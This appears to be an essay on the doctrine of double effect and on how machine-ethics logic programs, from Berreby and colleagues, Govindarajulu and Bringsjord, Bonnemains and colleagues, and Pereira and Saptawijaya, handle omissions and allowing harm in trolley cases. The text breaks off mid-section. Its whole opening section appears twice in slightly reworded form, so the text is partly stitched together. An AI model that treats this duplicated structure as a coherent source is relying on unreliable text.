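# Omissions and allowing harm in formal models of double effect

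## Double effect, doing and allowing, and the formal tools

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy that an agent may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. He argued that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than the defence needs. Catholic theologians later turned the doctrine into a list of conditions, and since at least 2007 computer scientists have written programs that check such conditions.

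Philosophers can apply the doctrine to a story without settling what counts as doing nothing in it, but programmers must specify which options exist, what follows from each, and what happens if the machine takes none of them.

### The four conditions

The traditional formulations differ in wording but agree that an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if all of these hold:

- Nature of the act: the act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
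- Intention: the agent aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
- Means: the good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
- Proportionality: the good effect is weighty enough to make up for the bad one.

Many defenders add that the agent must look for less harmful ways to the same end.

The standard test cases involve a runaway trolley heading for five track workmen. In the switch case, from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley, and everyone she asked said that no one may push the man.

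*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) applies the conditions of double effect to both cases. Throwing the switch meets the conditions because the act is indifferent in itself, five lives outweigh one, and the death of the man on the side track is not a means to saving the five. They survive because the trolley leaves their track, and they would survive even if he did not die. On the footbridge the numbers are the same, and the paper also counts a push, taken alone, as indifferent. But the trolley stops because it hits the man, so the push fails the conditions on means and intention.

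Thomson's check for this is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander can still save the five, but the pusher can't. Thomson did not think this check was enough to settle whether an act is permissible. If the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body keeps the trolley from reaching them, the bystander needs him there, but she still thought turning the trolley was permissible.

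Some of the conditions need interpreting before anyone can code them. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, points out that every bare bodily movement is morally neutral, so the condition on the nature of the act rules nothing out unless it concerns the act as the agent's intention describes it. The choice of description matters in the footbridge case. Thomson holds that shoving a person infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, and under that description the push may fail this first condition.

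Roughley also distinguishes two readings of the means condition, one about causes and one about the agent's plan. Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions depot, foreseeing that children nearby will die, and the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The causal reading forbids the bombing because of a chain of events the pilot never planned, yet would have permitted it had the bombing achieved nothing. Roughley considers this absurd and adopts the plan reading, which makes the means condition a special case of the intention condition. Berreby and colleagues merge the two conditions in the opposite direction, by having their program count whatever serves causally as a means as intended. This is practical, since a program can compute a causal chain and has no access to an agent's mind, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on what the model counts as a cause.

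### Doing harm and allowing it

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the conditions has the agent "permit" the bad effect, and this wording invites a mix-up. Whether an agent does harm or allows it is a question about how the agent's behaviour relates to the harm. Whether the agent intends the harm or only foresees it is a question about the agent's plan. Roughley calls the two distinctions orthogonal, and all four combinations occur:

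| | The agent intends the harm | The agent only foresees the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the harm | Pushing the man off the footbridge | Turning the trolley onto the one man |
| The agent allows the harm | Refusing a beggar food so that he dies and researchers can use his body | Withholding a scarce drug from one patient, who needs all of it, to save five who need a fifth each |

Both cases in the bottom row come from Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which brought the doctrine into the trolley debate. Foot took the doctrine seriously because its opponents seemed forced to accept ugly conclusions. They had to explain why a tram driver may steer towards one man rather than five, but a judge may not frame and execute one innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages. Double effect can explain the difference, since only the judge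 needs the one man's death to save the five.

Philippa Foot had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred another explanation. On her account, people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to aid them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver of a runaway tram will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. A judge who frames an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot would be injuring one person to aid others. When a scarce drug can save either one patient or several, the choice is between duties to aid, so the larger number should be saved.

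The two theories agree on all these cases. To separate them, Foot imagined five hospital patients whom the doctors can save by making a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient they cannot move. His death would be a side effect of no use to the doctors, and five lives are weighed against one, just as with the drug. Yet making the gas seems plainly wrong and withholding the drug does not. Negative duties explain this difference, but double effect seemingly can't. Foot concluded that the distinction between intending and foreseeing has "only a quite subsidiary role". She still gave it some role, because letting the beggar die in order to get his body looked to her more like a breach of a negative duty than a failure to help.

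There is less agreement about the cases than Foot supposed. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying directly after Foot's essay, saw nothing wrong in giving the single patient the whole dose, since none of the other five could say that he was owed the drug. Thomson's switch case is a more serious objection. A bystander can either throw the switch, which kills one person, or leave it alone and let five die. If the bystander may throw it, killing one cannot always be worse than letting five die.

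Thomson changed her mind about the switch in 2008, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The entry also includes a variant from Frances Kamm that seems to me the best evidence that the distinction still matters.

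## Double effect, doing and allowing, and the formal tools

Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, an agent may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with the doctrine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. He argued that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than necessary. Catholic theologians later turned the idea into a list of conditions, and since at least 2007 computer scientists have written programs that check such conditions.

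Philosophers can apply the doctrine of double effect to a story without settling what counts as doing nothing in it, but programmers have to specify which options exist, what follows from each, and what happens if the machine takes none of them.

### The four conditions

The traditional formulations differ in wording but agree that an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if all of these hold:

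- Nature of the act: the act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
- Intention: the agent aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
- Means: the good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
- Proportionality: the good effect is weighty enough to make up for the bad one.

Many defenders add that the agent must look for less harmful ways to the same end.

The standard test cases involve a runaway trolley heading for five track workmen. In the switch case, from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Thomson thought it was permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley, and everybody she asked said pushing the man would be wrong.

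Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, test both cases against the conditions. Throwing a switch is indifferent in itself. The five survive because the trolley leaves their track, and they would survive whether or not the man on the side track died, so his death is not a means of saving them. Five lives also outweigh one, so throwing the switch meets the conditions. The numbers are the same in the footbridge case, and Berreby and colleagues count a push as indifferent in itself too. But the trolley stops because it hits the man, so the push fails the conditions on means and intention.

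To check whether an agent needs the victim, Thomson imagines that the one man vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander could still save the five, but the pusher couldn't. She did not think this check alone settled whether an act is permissible. If the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body keeps the trolley from reaching them, the bystander does need him there, but Thomson still thought turning the trolley was permissible.

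Some of the conditions need interpreting before anyone can code them. Roughley points out in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* that bare bodily movements are morally neutral, so the nature-of-the-act condition is empty unless it concerns the act as described in the agent's intention. The choice of description matters in the footbridge case. Thomson holds that shoving a person infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, so the push, described as a shove, arguably also fails the nature-of-the-act condition.

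Roughley also finds two readings of the means condition, one about causes and one about the agent's plan. Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions depot, foreseeing that children nearby will die, and the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The causal reading forbids the bombing because of a chain of events the pilot never planned, yet would have allowed it had the bombing achieved nothing. Roughley considers this absurd and adopts the reading about the plan, which makes the means condition a special case of the intention condition. Berreby and colleagues also merge the two conditions, but they do so by having their program count whatever serves causally as a means as intended. This is practical, since a program can compute a causal chain but has no access to an agent's mind. However, it makes the verdict depend heavily on what the model counts as a cause.

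### Doing harm and allowing it

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the conditions has the agent "permit" the bad effect, and this wording invites a mix-up. Whether an agent does harm or allows it is a question about how the agent's behaviour relates to the harm. Whether the agent intends the harm or only foresees it is a question about the agent's plan. Roughley calls the two distinctions orthogonal, and all four combinations occur:

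| | The agent intends the harm | The agent only foresees the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the harm | Pushing the man off the footbridge | Turning the trolley onto the one man |
| The agent allows the harm | Refusing a beggar food so that he dies and researchers can use his body | Withholding a scarce drug from one patient, who needs all of it, to save five who need a fifth each |

Both cases in the bottom row come from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which began the trolley debate. Foot took the doctrine seriously because its opponents seemed committed to ugly conclusions. If a tram driver may steer towards one man rather than five, why may a judge not frame and execute one innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages? According to double effect, the cases differ because the judge needs the man's death and the driver doesn't.

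Foot had once found such arguments for double effect conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred another explanation. People have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to aid them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to aid others. The choice about the scarce drug is only about whom to aid, so the drug should go to the larger number.

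The two theories agree on all these cases. To find a case where they differ, Foot imagined five hospital patients whom the doctors can save by manufacturing a gas, a process that releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient they cannot move. His death would be a side effect of saving five people, just as in the drug case. Yet making the gas seems plainly wrong, while withholding the drug does not. Negative duties explain the difference, but double effect apparently can't. Foot concluded that the distinction between intending and foreseeing has "only a quite subsidiary role". She still gave it some role, because letting the beggar die in order to get his body seemed to her more like a breach of a negative duty than a failure to help.

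Elizabeth Anscombe, replying directly after Foot's essay, disagreed with her. Anscombe saw nothing wrong with giving the single patient the whole dose, since none of the other five could say that the doctor owed it to him. Thomson's switch case is a stronger objection. A bystander must choose between throwing the switch, which kills one person, and leaving it alone, which lets five die. If the bystander may throw it, killing one cannot always be worse than letting five die.

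Thomson changed her mind in 2008 about whether the bystander may turn the trolley, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* records. Even if her earlier view that he may was right, a variant from Frances Kamm suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing harm still matters morally. If there are five men on each track, the death toll is the same either way, yet the bystander clearly must not turn the trolley.

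James Rachels denied that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. In his pair of cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction bears more on justification than on blame. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but an unjustified letting-die can be just as bad as an unjustified killing. A programmer who agreed with Rachels could use one proportionality threshold for both kinds of harm, whereas Quinn's view would require a separate threshold for each.

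### Not doing, omitting, refraining and allowing

Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, holds that not doing something is an omission only if there is some further factor, such as an earlier intention or a duty to do it. He mentions that he is not now hunting hippo, which ordinary speakers would hardly call an omission. They would call it an omission if he had meant to buy milk on the way home and forgot. Formal models can require only ability, so that an agent omits any action they could have performed but did not.

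Refraining takes more. It is an omission the agent chooses, knowing that it could act. In *Negative Agency*, Clarke gives a set of conditions that together suffice:

- the agent is able to act and has the opportunity;
- the agent believes this;
- the agent intends not to act;
- that intention prevents the action while leaving the agent in control;
- the agent is aware of not acting.

Someone who decides against a chocolate, with her arms hanging loosely at her sides, can meet all of these conditions without performing any action. A street mime holding a pose, by contrast, keeps still by constantly making small adjustments to her muscles, so her not moving is something she does. Refraining therefore sometimes involves an event and sometimes, on Clarke's view, involves no entity of any kind.

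The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* sets out how logicians of agency define refraining. If B*p* stands for "the agent brings it about that *p*", then refraining from *p* is B¬B*p*, meaning that the agent brings it about that she does not bring it about that *p*. Merely not bringing *p* about, ¬B*p*, is weaker and does not imply refraining.

Allowing is a relation to an outcome, and the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't match the one between acting and omitting. Foot distinguishes two kinds of allowing. In forbearing to prevent, a sequence of events is already under way and the agent doesn't do something that could stop it, as when a person lets a leaking tap run. In enabling, the agent removes an obstacle that was holding the sequence back, as when he pulls out a plug and lets the water drain. Enabling requires an action, even though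 it is a kind of allowing. Conversely, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by an omission, rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it. A program that labels every action a doing and every omission an allowing therefore assumes an answer to cases that philosophers dispute.

The hardest cases to classify as doing or allowing harm are those where the agent removes a barrier or withdraws aid. When a doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others, most people see this as letting the one die. When a firefighter sets up a net under a man falling from a burning building and the man's enemy pulls it away, this looks like killing. Yet both agents actively removed something that was protecting a person from death. Jeff McMahan proposes that removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent had provided it, and only if it either needed more from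 the agent to continue or had not yet started to work. Samuel Rickless counts all such cases as allowing, and attributes the contrary intuition about the net to the enemy's malice. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count them all as doing, and several other writers want a third category. Modellers therefore have no settled answer to adopt, and McMahan's would also require the model to record who provided each protection, which a bare list of events and effects leaves out.

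### A lamp in the event calculus

The event calculus is a way of reasoning about events and change that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Its basic objects are fluents, which are properties that can change over time, and events, which happen at particular times and change them. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, illustrate it with a lamp. The fluent is "the light is on". One event, turning the light on, initiates the fluent, and another, turning it off, terminates it. The story is that somebody turns the light on at time 10 and off at time 20. In slightly simplified form, the main rule is:

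```
holds(F, T2)  if  happens(E, T1)  and  T1 < T2
              and  initiates(E, F)
              and  not stopped(F, between T1 and T2)
```

Is the light on at 15? An event at time 10 initiated the fluent, and no terminating event falls between 10 and 15, so yes. At 25 the answer is no, because the event at 20 falls in between. The full answer is every time after 10, up to and including 20. (At 20 exactly, the switching-off does not yet lie in the past.)

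A fluent keeps its value until an event changes it, a rule called inertia, so modellers don't have to state that the lamp is still on at 11, at 12 and so on. They can exempt particular fluents from this rule. Berreby and colleagues exempt the trolley's position, since the trolley stays on each section of track for only one step. They also add automatic events, which occur as soon as their conditions hold, without an agent choosing them. The trolley rolling onto the next section is an automatic event, and a timer switching off the lamp would be another.

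The "not" in the rule is negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if it cannot be derived. In a logic program, "not stopped" therefore succeeds when the attempt to derive "stopped" fails. Negation as failure is standard in answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which the computer searches for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain only what the rules support. A related convention treats any event that isn't listed as not having happened. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set Programming* (2024) includes a light-switch example from Erik Mueller in which TurnOn happens only at time 1/2 and TurnOff only at time 4.

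Suppose that Anna stands next to the lamp at time 15 and leaves it on. The story has no line for her, so "Anna turns the light off at 15" is not derivable and counts as false. It would also count as false if she were asleep, in another country, or not in the story at all. To represent an omission rather than mere not-doing, the modeller has to add a fluent for her being able to reach the switch. To represent refraining, the modeller also has to add what she believes and intends.

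Even then her omission has no effects. In the program of Berreby and colleagues, an event has consequences only if it occurs, and a fluent only if it holds and is a precondition of an event that occurs. Anna's leaving the switch alone is neither an event nor a fluent, so the light's being on at 16 traces back to whoever switched it on at 10. Berreby and colleagues see it as an advantage of the event calculus that events either occur or fail to occur, which gives a natural way to tell acting from omitting. The calculus does show that difference, but it represents an omission only as an event's failure to occur, which cannot start a causal chain in their program.

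*Causal Graph Justifications of Logic Programs* (2014) uses Judea Pearl's example of a lamp with two switches to examine what it would take to explain the lamp's state by what did not happen. The explanation would have to rule out every possible plan for switching the lamp off, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with time, even if nothing happens. The paper therefore treats an absence as a default that needs no explanation. This is sensible for lamps, but a program that judges whether somebody let a person die has to assess the failure to act, which this approach leaves out of the explanation.

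### The same lamp as a structural causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Let *P* be 1 if the power is live, *S* be 1 if somebody presses the switch, and *L* be 1 if the lamp lights. The equation is *L* = *S* × *P*. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller intervenes by replacing whatever normally determines *S* with a fixed value, keeping the other equations, and recalculating. The lamp is lit when *P* = 1 and *S* = 1, but if the modeller sets *S* to 0, it is dark. Pressing the switch was therefore a but-for cause of the lamp lighting, meaning that the lamp would not have lit without it.

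The but-for test is known to fail when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so under the test her throw doesn't count as a cause. Researchers have used the same equations to write more elaborate definitions of causation to handle such cases.

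Omissions don't raise the problem here that they raise in the event calculus, because *S* = 0 is a value like any other. If someone leaves the switch alone while the power is live, *S* = 0 is a but-for cause of the darkness. But the equations don't distinguish this omission from an action. We can define a new variable *N* = 1 − *S*, for "leaves the switch alone", and write *L* = (1 − *N*) × *P*. Every prediction stays the same, but the omission now has the value 1 and the pressing has the value 0. Batusov (2019), in *Logical Foundations for AC*, lists this among the problems of the approach: the absence of an event is equivalent to the presence of its opposite. Hopkins and Pearl, in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, also found structural models too limited in what they can express about one event causing another, and moved to the situation calculus, another logic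 of actions and change. A modeller can label one value as the omission, but that label comes from outside the equations.

One outcome can also have many omissions among its causes. Suppose ten people are in a dark room, and the lamp lights (*L* = 1) if at least one of them presses the switch, but nobody does. If any one of them had pressed it, the lamp would have come on, so each person's not pressing is a but-for cause of the darkness. This includes the caretaker, whose job it was to light the lamp, and a visitor who didn't know there was a lamp.

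## Deciding whether doing nothing is an option to be judged

Before working out how to represent an omission, a modeller has to decide whether the program should judge doing nothing. Trolley stories present doing nothing as an option, since the bystander either throws the switch or leaves it alone. Berreby and colleagues also describe "no action at all" as the alternative to throwing the switch, but their program doesn't include it.

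### A program that must act

Their model puts the switch and the footbridge into one scene, with five people on the main track, one on the side track and an onlooker on the bridge. One rule generates the agent's choices and another filters them. Slightly simplified:

```
choose exactly one of   occurs(push, 0),  occurs(switch, 0)
reject if               occurs(A, T)  and  impermissible(A, T)
```

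The solver builds one candidate in which the agent pushes the onlooker and another in which the agent throws the switch. The solver follows each through to the crash and rejects any candidate whose action fails the double-effect conditions. Each remaining candidate is an answer set, a complete and consistent account of what happens. With five people ahead and one on the side track, the only answer set has the agent throwing the switch.

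When one person is ahead and five are on the side track, Berreby and colleagues report that throwing the switch becomes impermissible, since more people would die. The push remains impermissible. It would trade one life for one, which their proportionality rule allows, but it fails the means condition whatever the numbers. The solver rejects both candidates, so there is no answer set. The agent should obviously leave the switch alone, but the program cannot return that answer.

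Berreby and colleagues accept that there may be no answer set, and a user could take an empty result to mean "do nothing". That would be risky, because a solver also returns an empty result when a programmer's mistake has made the rules inconsistent. It also wouldn't help with Kamm's case of five people on each track, where turning the trolley is wrong. The proportionality rule rejects an action only if its harm is strictly greater than its benefit, so turning the trolley passes. Pushing still fails, so the program's only answer set has the agent turning the trolley onto the second group of five.

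An easy repair is to change "exactly one" to "at most one", which adds a candidate where the agent does nothing and the trolley hits whoever is ahead. The filter rejects a candidate only if it contains an impermissible action, so it can never reject this one, where the agent takes no action. The crash is an automatic event, and the program evaluates only the agent's actions. The table gives the results that follow from the published rules under each version.

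| Situation | Exactly one action | At most one action |
|---|---|---|
| Five ahead, one on the side track | Switch | Switch or no action |
| One ahead, five on the side track | No answer set | No action |
| Five on each track | Switch | Switch or no action |
| Five ahead, pushing is the only available action | No answer set | No action |
| Five ahead, nobody on the side track | Switch | Switch or no action |

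In the last row, flipping the switch would save five people with no bad effects, yet the repaired program permits leaving it alone. The small change to the choice rule adds a large moral assumption, that allowing harm never needs a justification. This assumption is incompatible with Foot's positive duties. The repair also doesn't fully deal with Kamm's case, because turning the trolley is still permissible.

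The original program never evaluates inaction, but it relies on what would happen without the action. The switch counts as preventing the crash on the main track only because that crash would otherwise have happened. Berreby and colleagues considered simulating both courses of events and comparing the results, but preferred to trace preconditions. The crash requires the trolley to be on the main track, and the switch removes that precondition while all the others hold.

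### Counting the lives an action saves

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) do run both simulations in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Their program uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, which extends the ordinary event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They argue that simpler logics mishandle mental states. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. If "knows" is treated as an ordinary relation, the program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the setup. A separate operator for intention also lets them state what an agent intends without inferring it from the causal chain.

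Their central definition is a predicate that applies to an action α carried out by an agent at time *t* and evaluated up to a time horizon *H*. The conditions on intention and means are much the same as in the traditional list. Here, though, the condition on the nature of the act requires that the action is not forbidden, and proportionality requires that its net utility is greater than a threshold γ.

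Their informal version adds the condition that the agent would rather not have to perform the action. This is the only condition that refers to not acting, and they leave it for future work because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

The net utility condition uses a function μ(*f*, *y*), which gives the value of fluent *f* at time *y*:

```
net utility = sum, over each time y from t+1 to H, of
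                (total μ(f, y) for the fluents f that α initiates)
              − (total μ(f, y) for the fluents f that α terminates)
```

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's switch case, the trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, and a third person, P3, is on the other track. The fluent "P is dead" has the value −1 for each person, everything else has the value 0, and the threshold is 0.5. They report that throwing the switch complies but don't give the sum, which can be worked out from their definitions. One time step is enough because every step contributes the same amount.

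Throwing the switch leads to P3's death, so it initiates "P3 is dead", which contributes −1. P1 and P2 are alive before and after the agent acts, so "P1 is dead" and "P2 is dead" were never true, and throwing the switch can't have terminated either statement in the ordinary sense of the event calculus. The net utility is −1, so throwing the switch fails.

Using "alive" instead of "dead" makes no difference. If "P is alive" has the value +1, the switch terminates "P3 is alive", which again gives −1. P1 and P2 stay alive by inertia, so the action initiates nothing that could count in its favour.

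The switch passes only if the two deaths that never occurred count as terminated. The sum is then −1 − (−2) = +1, which is above 0.5. A natural way to get this result is to count a fluent as terminated if it would have held without the action but doesn't hold with it, which makes the run without the action the baseline.

The paper's results fit this derivation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated the switch case both with and without the action, and they say that these simulations help to compute the net utility condition. They also report that the switch and footbridge cases differ only on the means condition, so the switch case must have satisfied the net utility condition, which it couldn't have done under the literal reading. But the formula mentions only what the action initiates and terminates, so a machine programmed to follow it literally would not throw the switch.

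If the predicate were applied to doing nothing, inaction would fail in every situation, even with nobody on the tracks. Measured against itself, doing nothing initiates and terminates no fluents, so its net utility is 0, which is below the threshold. In the repaired version of the earlier program, by contrast, inaction can't fail. Neither definition was designed to judge inaction, and in both cases the verdict is the same whatever is at stake.

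The calculus can be used to criticise inaction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give their agent an explicit obligation to save P1 and P2, and the program derives the agent's intentions from it. Leaving the switch alone would breach that obligation, but the double-effect predicate doesn't test for this. This could matter in practice, because they also suggest using the predicate to verify existing AI systems, including a check that an agent complies at all times. If that check covers only the actions an agent takes, a machine that never acts will pass it.

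### Doing nothing with the deaths built in

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, deliberately put doing nothing on the list. They argue that a program which reasons only about actions will struggle with choices such as not intervening or letting another agent do something. Their basic unit is therefore a decision, which is a choice either to perform an action or to do nothing and let the world evolve. The modeller links each decision to an event, and each event to the state of the world that results. In the footbridge case, "push" leads to "trolley hits the man" and "do nothing" leads to "trolley hits five people". The verdicts are:

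| Decision | Nature of the decision | Means | Proportionality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Fails (bad) | Fails | Passes | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Passes (neutral) | Passes | Fails | Unacceptable |

The good effect of doing nothing is that the man on the bridge stays alive, and five deaths are disproportionate to that benefit. Bonnemains and colleagues also tested a utilitarian model, which accepts only pushing him, and a deontological one, which accepts only doing nothing. Only the double effect model rejects both. This is odd, because people usually invoke double effect to explain why the bystander should not push. The model applies the same proportionality test to inaction as to action, so it can leave an agent with no permissible option.

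The neutral rating for doing nothing is an assumption, and Bonnemains and colleagues say that such ratings are especially hard to assign when the decision isn't linked to an action. For example, it is hard to say whether doing nothing is bad when the agent sees one person lying to another.

The modeller also has to choose when to list inaction as an option. In the other main example, a drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before it can, a missile heads for a shed near some civilians. The drone can block this missile, which would destroy the drone, or carry on with its mission. Doing nothing isn't listed as an option. Letting the missile through is part of the decision to carry on, which has "humans harmed" among its effects. The program accepts that decision if the harm only has to be proportionate to one good effect, such as saving the factory,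 but rejects it if the harm has to be proportionate to every good effect, including the drone's own survival. Neither version of the test considers that the launcher would be doing the harm and the drone only allowing it.

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object to building deaths into the options, and cite Bonnemains and colleagues as an example. If an option has somebody's death as an intrinsic effect, they argue, the option itself looks intrinsically bad, and pulling the lever becomes something like shooting a person. The definitions of Berreby and colleagues show how this can happen. In their program an event is undesirable if one of its direct effects violates a right, and an undesirable action fails the condition on the nature of the act. Suppose that a modeller added these two lines:

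```
effect(switch,      not alive(the one))
effect(do_nothing,  not alive(the five))
```

If staying alive is a right, both options now fail the first condition, before the program counts any lives or checks the means. Berreby and colleagues avoid this by having the switch directly affect only the trolley's position. The death comes several steps later, when the trolley reaches the man.

The objection is a sound warning, but it doesn't quite apply to Bonnemains and colleagues. They set the nature of a decision by hand rather than deriving it from its effects, and they class doing nothing as neutral despite the five deaths. However, their encoding provides no way to work out why the people died, because the modeller has written the link from decision to collision directly into the program.

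Sarmiento and colleagues also criticise programs that compare the world before the action with the world afterwards and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track, such a program attributes the death to the person at the lever. Comparing a run with the action to a run without it would avoid this mistake, because the hitman shoots in both runs.

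Their remedy is to describe both options by their effect on the trolley's movement and let the program derive the deaths through a chain of causes. This works well for pulling the lever. How to describe doing nothing is less clear, since the trolley would roll on the same way without a bystander. With no change in its movement to record, the program can't trace the five deaths to anyone's choice. Some later programs therefore represent omissions as events, and HERA, a system that judges actions using structural causal models, has a variable for refraining.

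### Watching the trolley go straight

The oldest of these programs did judge inaction. In 2007 Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, encoded six trolley cases for ACORDA, a logic programming system that adopts a hypothesis, works out where it leads and then compares the outcomes. Each case has a hypothesis for intervening, such as throwing the switch, and the same alternative, called "watching". In simplified form, the rules for the switch case are:

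```
train_straight                     if  watching
end(die(5))                        if  train_straight

redirect_train                     if  throwing_switch
end(save_men, unintended_kill(1))  if  redirect_train  and  a man is on the side track
```

Pereira and Saptawijaya deliberately give the two endings different forms. They describe watching as an omission with only a negative consequence, whereas throwing the switch achieves a goal and also has a negative consequence.

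This difference in form affects the verdicts. The program first discards every option whose ending is "save the men by an intentional killing". Shoving the man off the footbridge has that ending. Watching can't have it, so watching always reaches the second stage, where the program compares numbers of deaths. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, give compact rules for this stage:

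- discard watching if more people would die that way than if the agent threw the switch;
- discard throwing the switch if at least as many people would die that way as by watching.

With five people ahead and one on the side track, the program discards the option of watching. With one ahead and five on the side track, it discards the option of throwing the switch, and the agent does nothing. It also discards throwing the switch when there are five on each track, as Kamm's case requires. These rules therefore handle both situations that the program with the forced choice could not handle. But at this stage the distinction between doing and allowing harm is only a tie-breaker, so the agent still throws the switch with five ahead and four on the side track.

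The program also goes further than the judgements it was built to match, which Pereira and Saptawijaya took from John Mikhail's research. Most people in that research judged that throwing the switch was permissible, but the program discards watching, so throwing the switch is the only choice left. The ban on intentional killing determines which interventions are allowed, and the comparison of deaths then makes the best one compulsory, which double effect on its own doesn't do.

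The program does not represent an agent's intention in doing nothing. It assigns the same ending, "five die", to a bystander who watches because he is horrified and one who watches because he wants the five dead. It therefore has no counterpart to Foot's case of the beggar. Its rule against intentional killing can apply only to interventions, which amounts to assuming that nobody can wrongfully intend a death by letting it happen.

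In one variant, the program needed a special rule to condemn an omission. Either a heavy man or a rock is next to Ian on the footbridge, and the program considers both possibilities. Ian should watch if it is the man but shove it if it is the rock, since that would stop the trolley without killing anyone. The usual comparison of deaths would give the wrong verdict because it compares outcomes across both possibilities. It would discard watching next to the man because shoving the rock is better, even though there is no rock in that situation. Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the comparison with a rule for this case alone, which discards any outcome where the five die and a rock was within reach. The program then gives the right verdicts, but only because the programmers had already identified the wrongful omission and written it into the rule.

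Their later programs left out watching. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, the agent can divert the trolley or not, but not diverting is only the negation of diverting, and no rule derives five deaths from it. The program tests whether an action's goal would still have come about without the harm. If not, the harm was a means and the action is impermissible. An agent that leaves the trolley alone has performed no action and achieved no goal, so the test does not apply.

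These programs still use not acting as a comparison. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, describe an agent that, in fog, diverts a trolley away from five people and onto what looks like a straight side track with a man on it. When the fog lifts, the track turns out to loop back towards the five, so only the man's body could have stopped the trolley. Had the agent known this, double effect would have ruled out diverting the trolley. To justify its action, the agent checks whether the five would have been saved if it had not diverted the trolley, and finds that they would not.

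## Writing omissions as events in event calculi and logic programs

In the programs so far, leaving the trolley alone either wasn't an option or led to deaths that the programmers had specified by hand. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, treat not acting as an event, so that a program can trace its consequences as it would an action's. They do this because people hold each other responsible for failing to act, for example for not rescuing a drowning child. They take no side on whether omissions really are events, but they need some such commitment to compute with omissions.

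Because philosophers find negative events problematic, Berreby and colleagues tie each omission to one particular action. If Anna stands by a pond while a child struggles in it, and she could throw a rope, swim out or phone for help, she commits three omissions, one for each action, rather than a single act of doing nothing.

### The rules for an omission

Slightly simplified, the rules are:

```
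available(A, T)         if  all preconditions of A hold at T
                        and not occurs(omit(A), T-1)

occurs(omit(A), T)      if  available(A, T)
                        and not performs(A, T)
                        and not overtaken(A, T)

effect(omit(A), F)      if  effect(A, not F)
effect(omit(A), not F)  if  effect(A, F)
```

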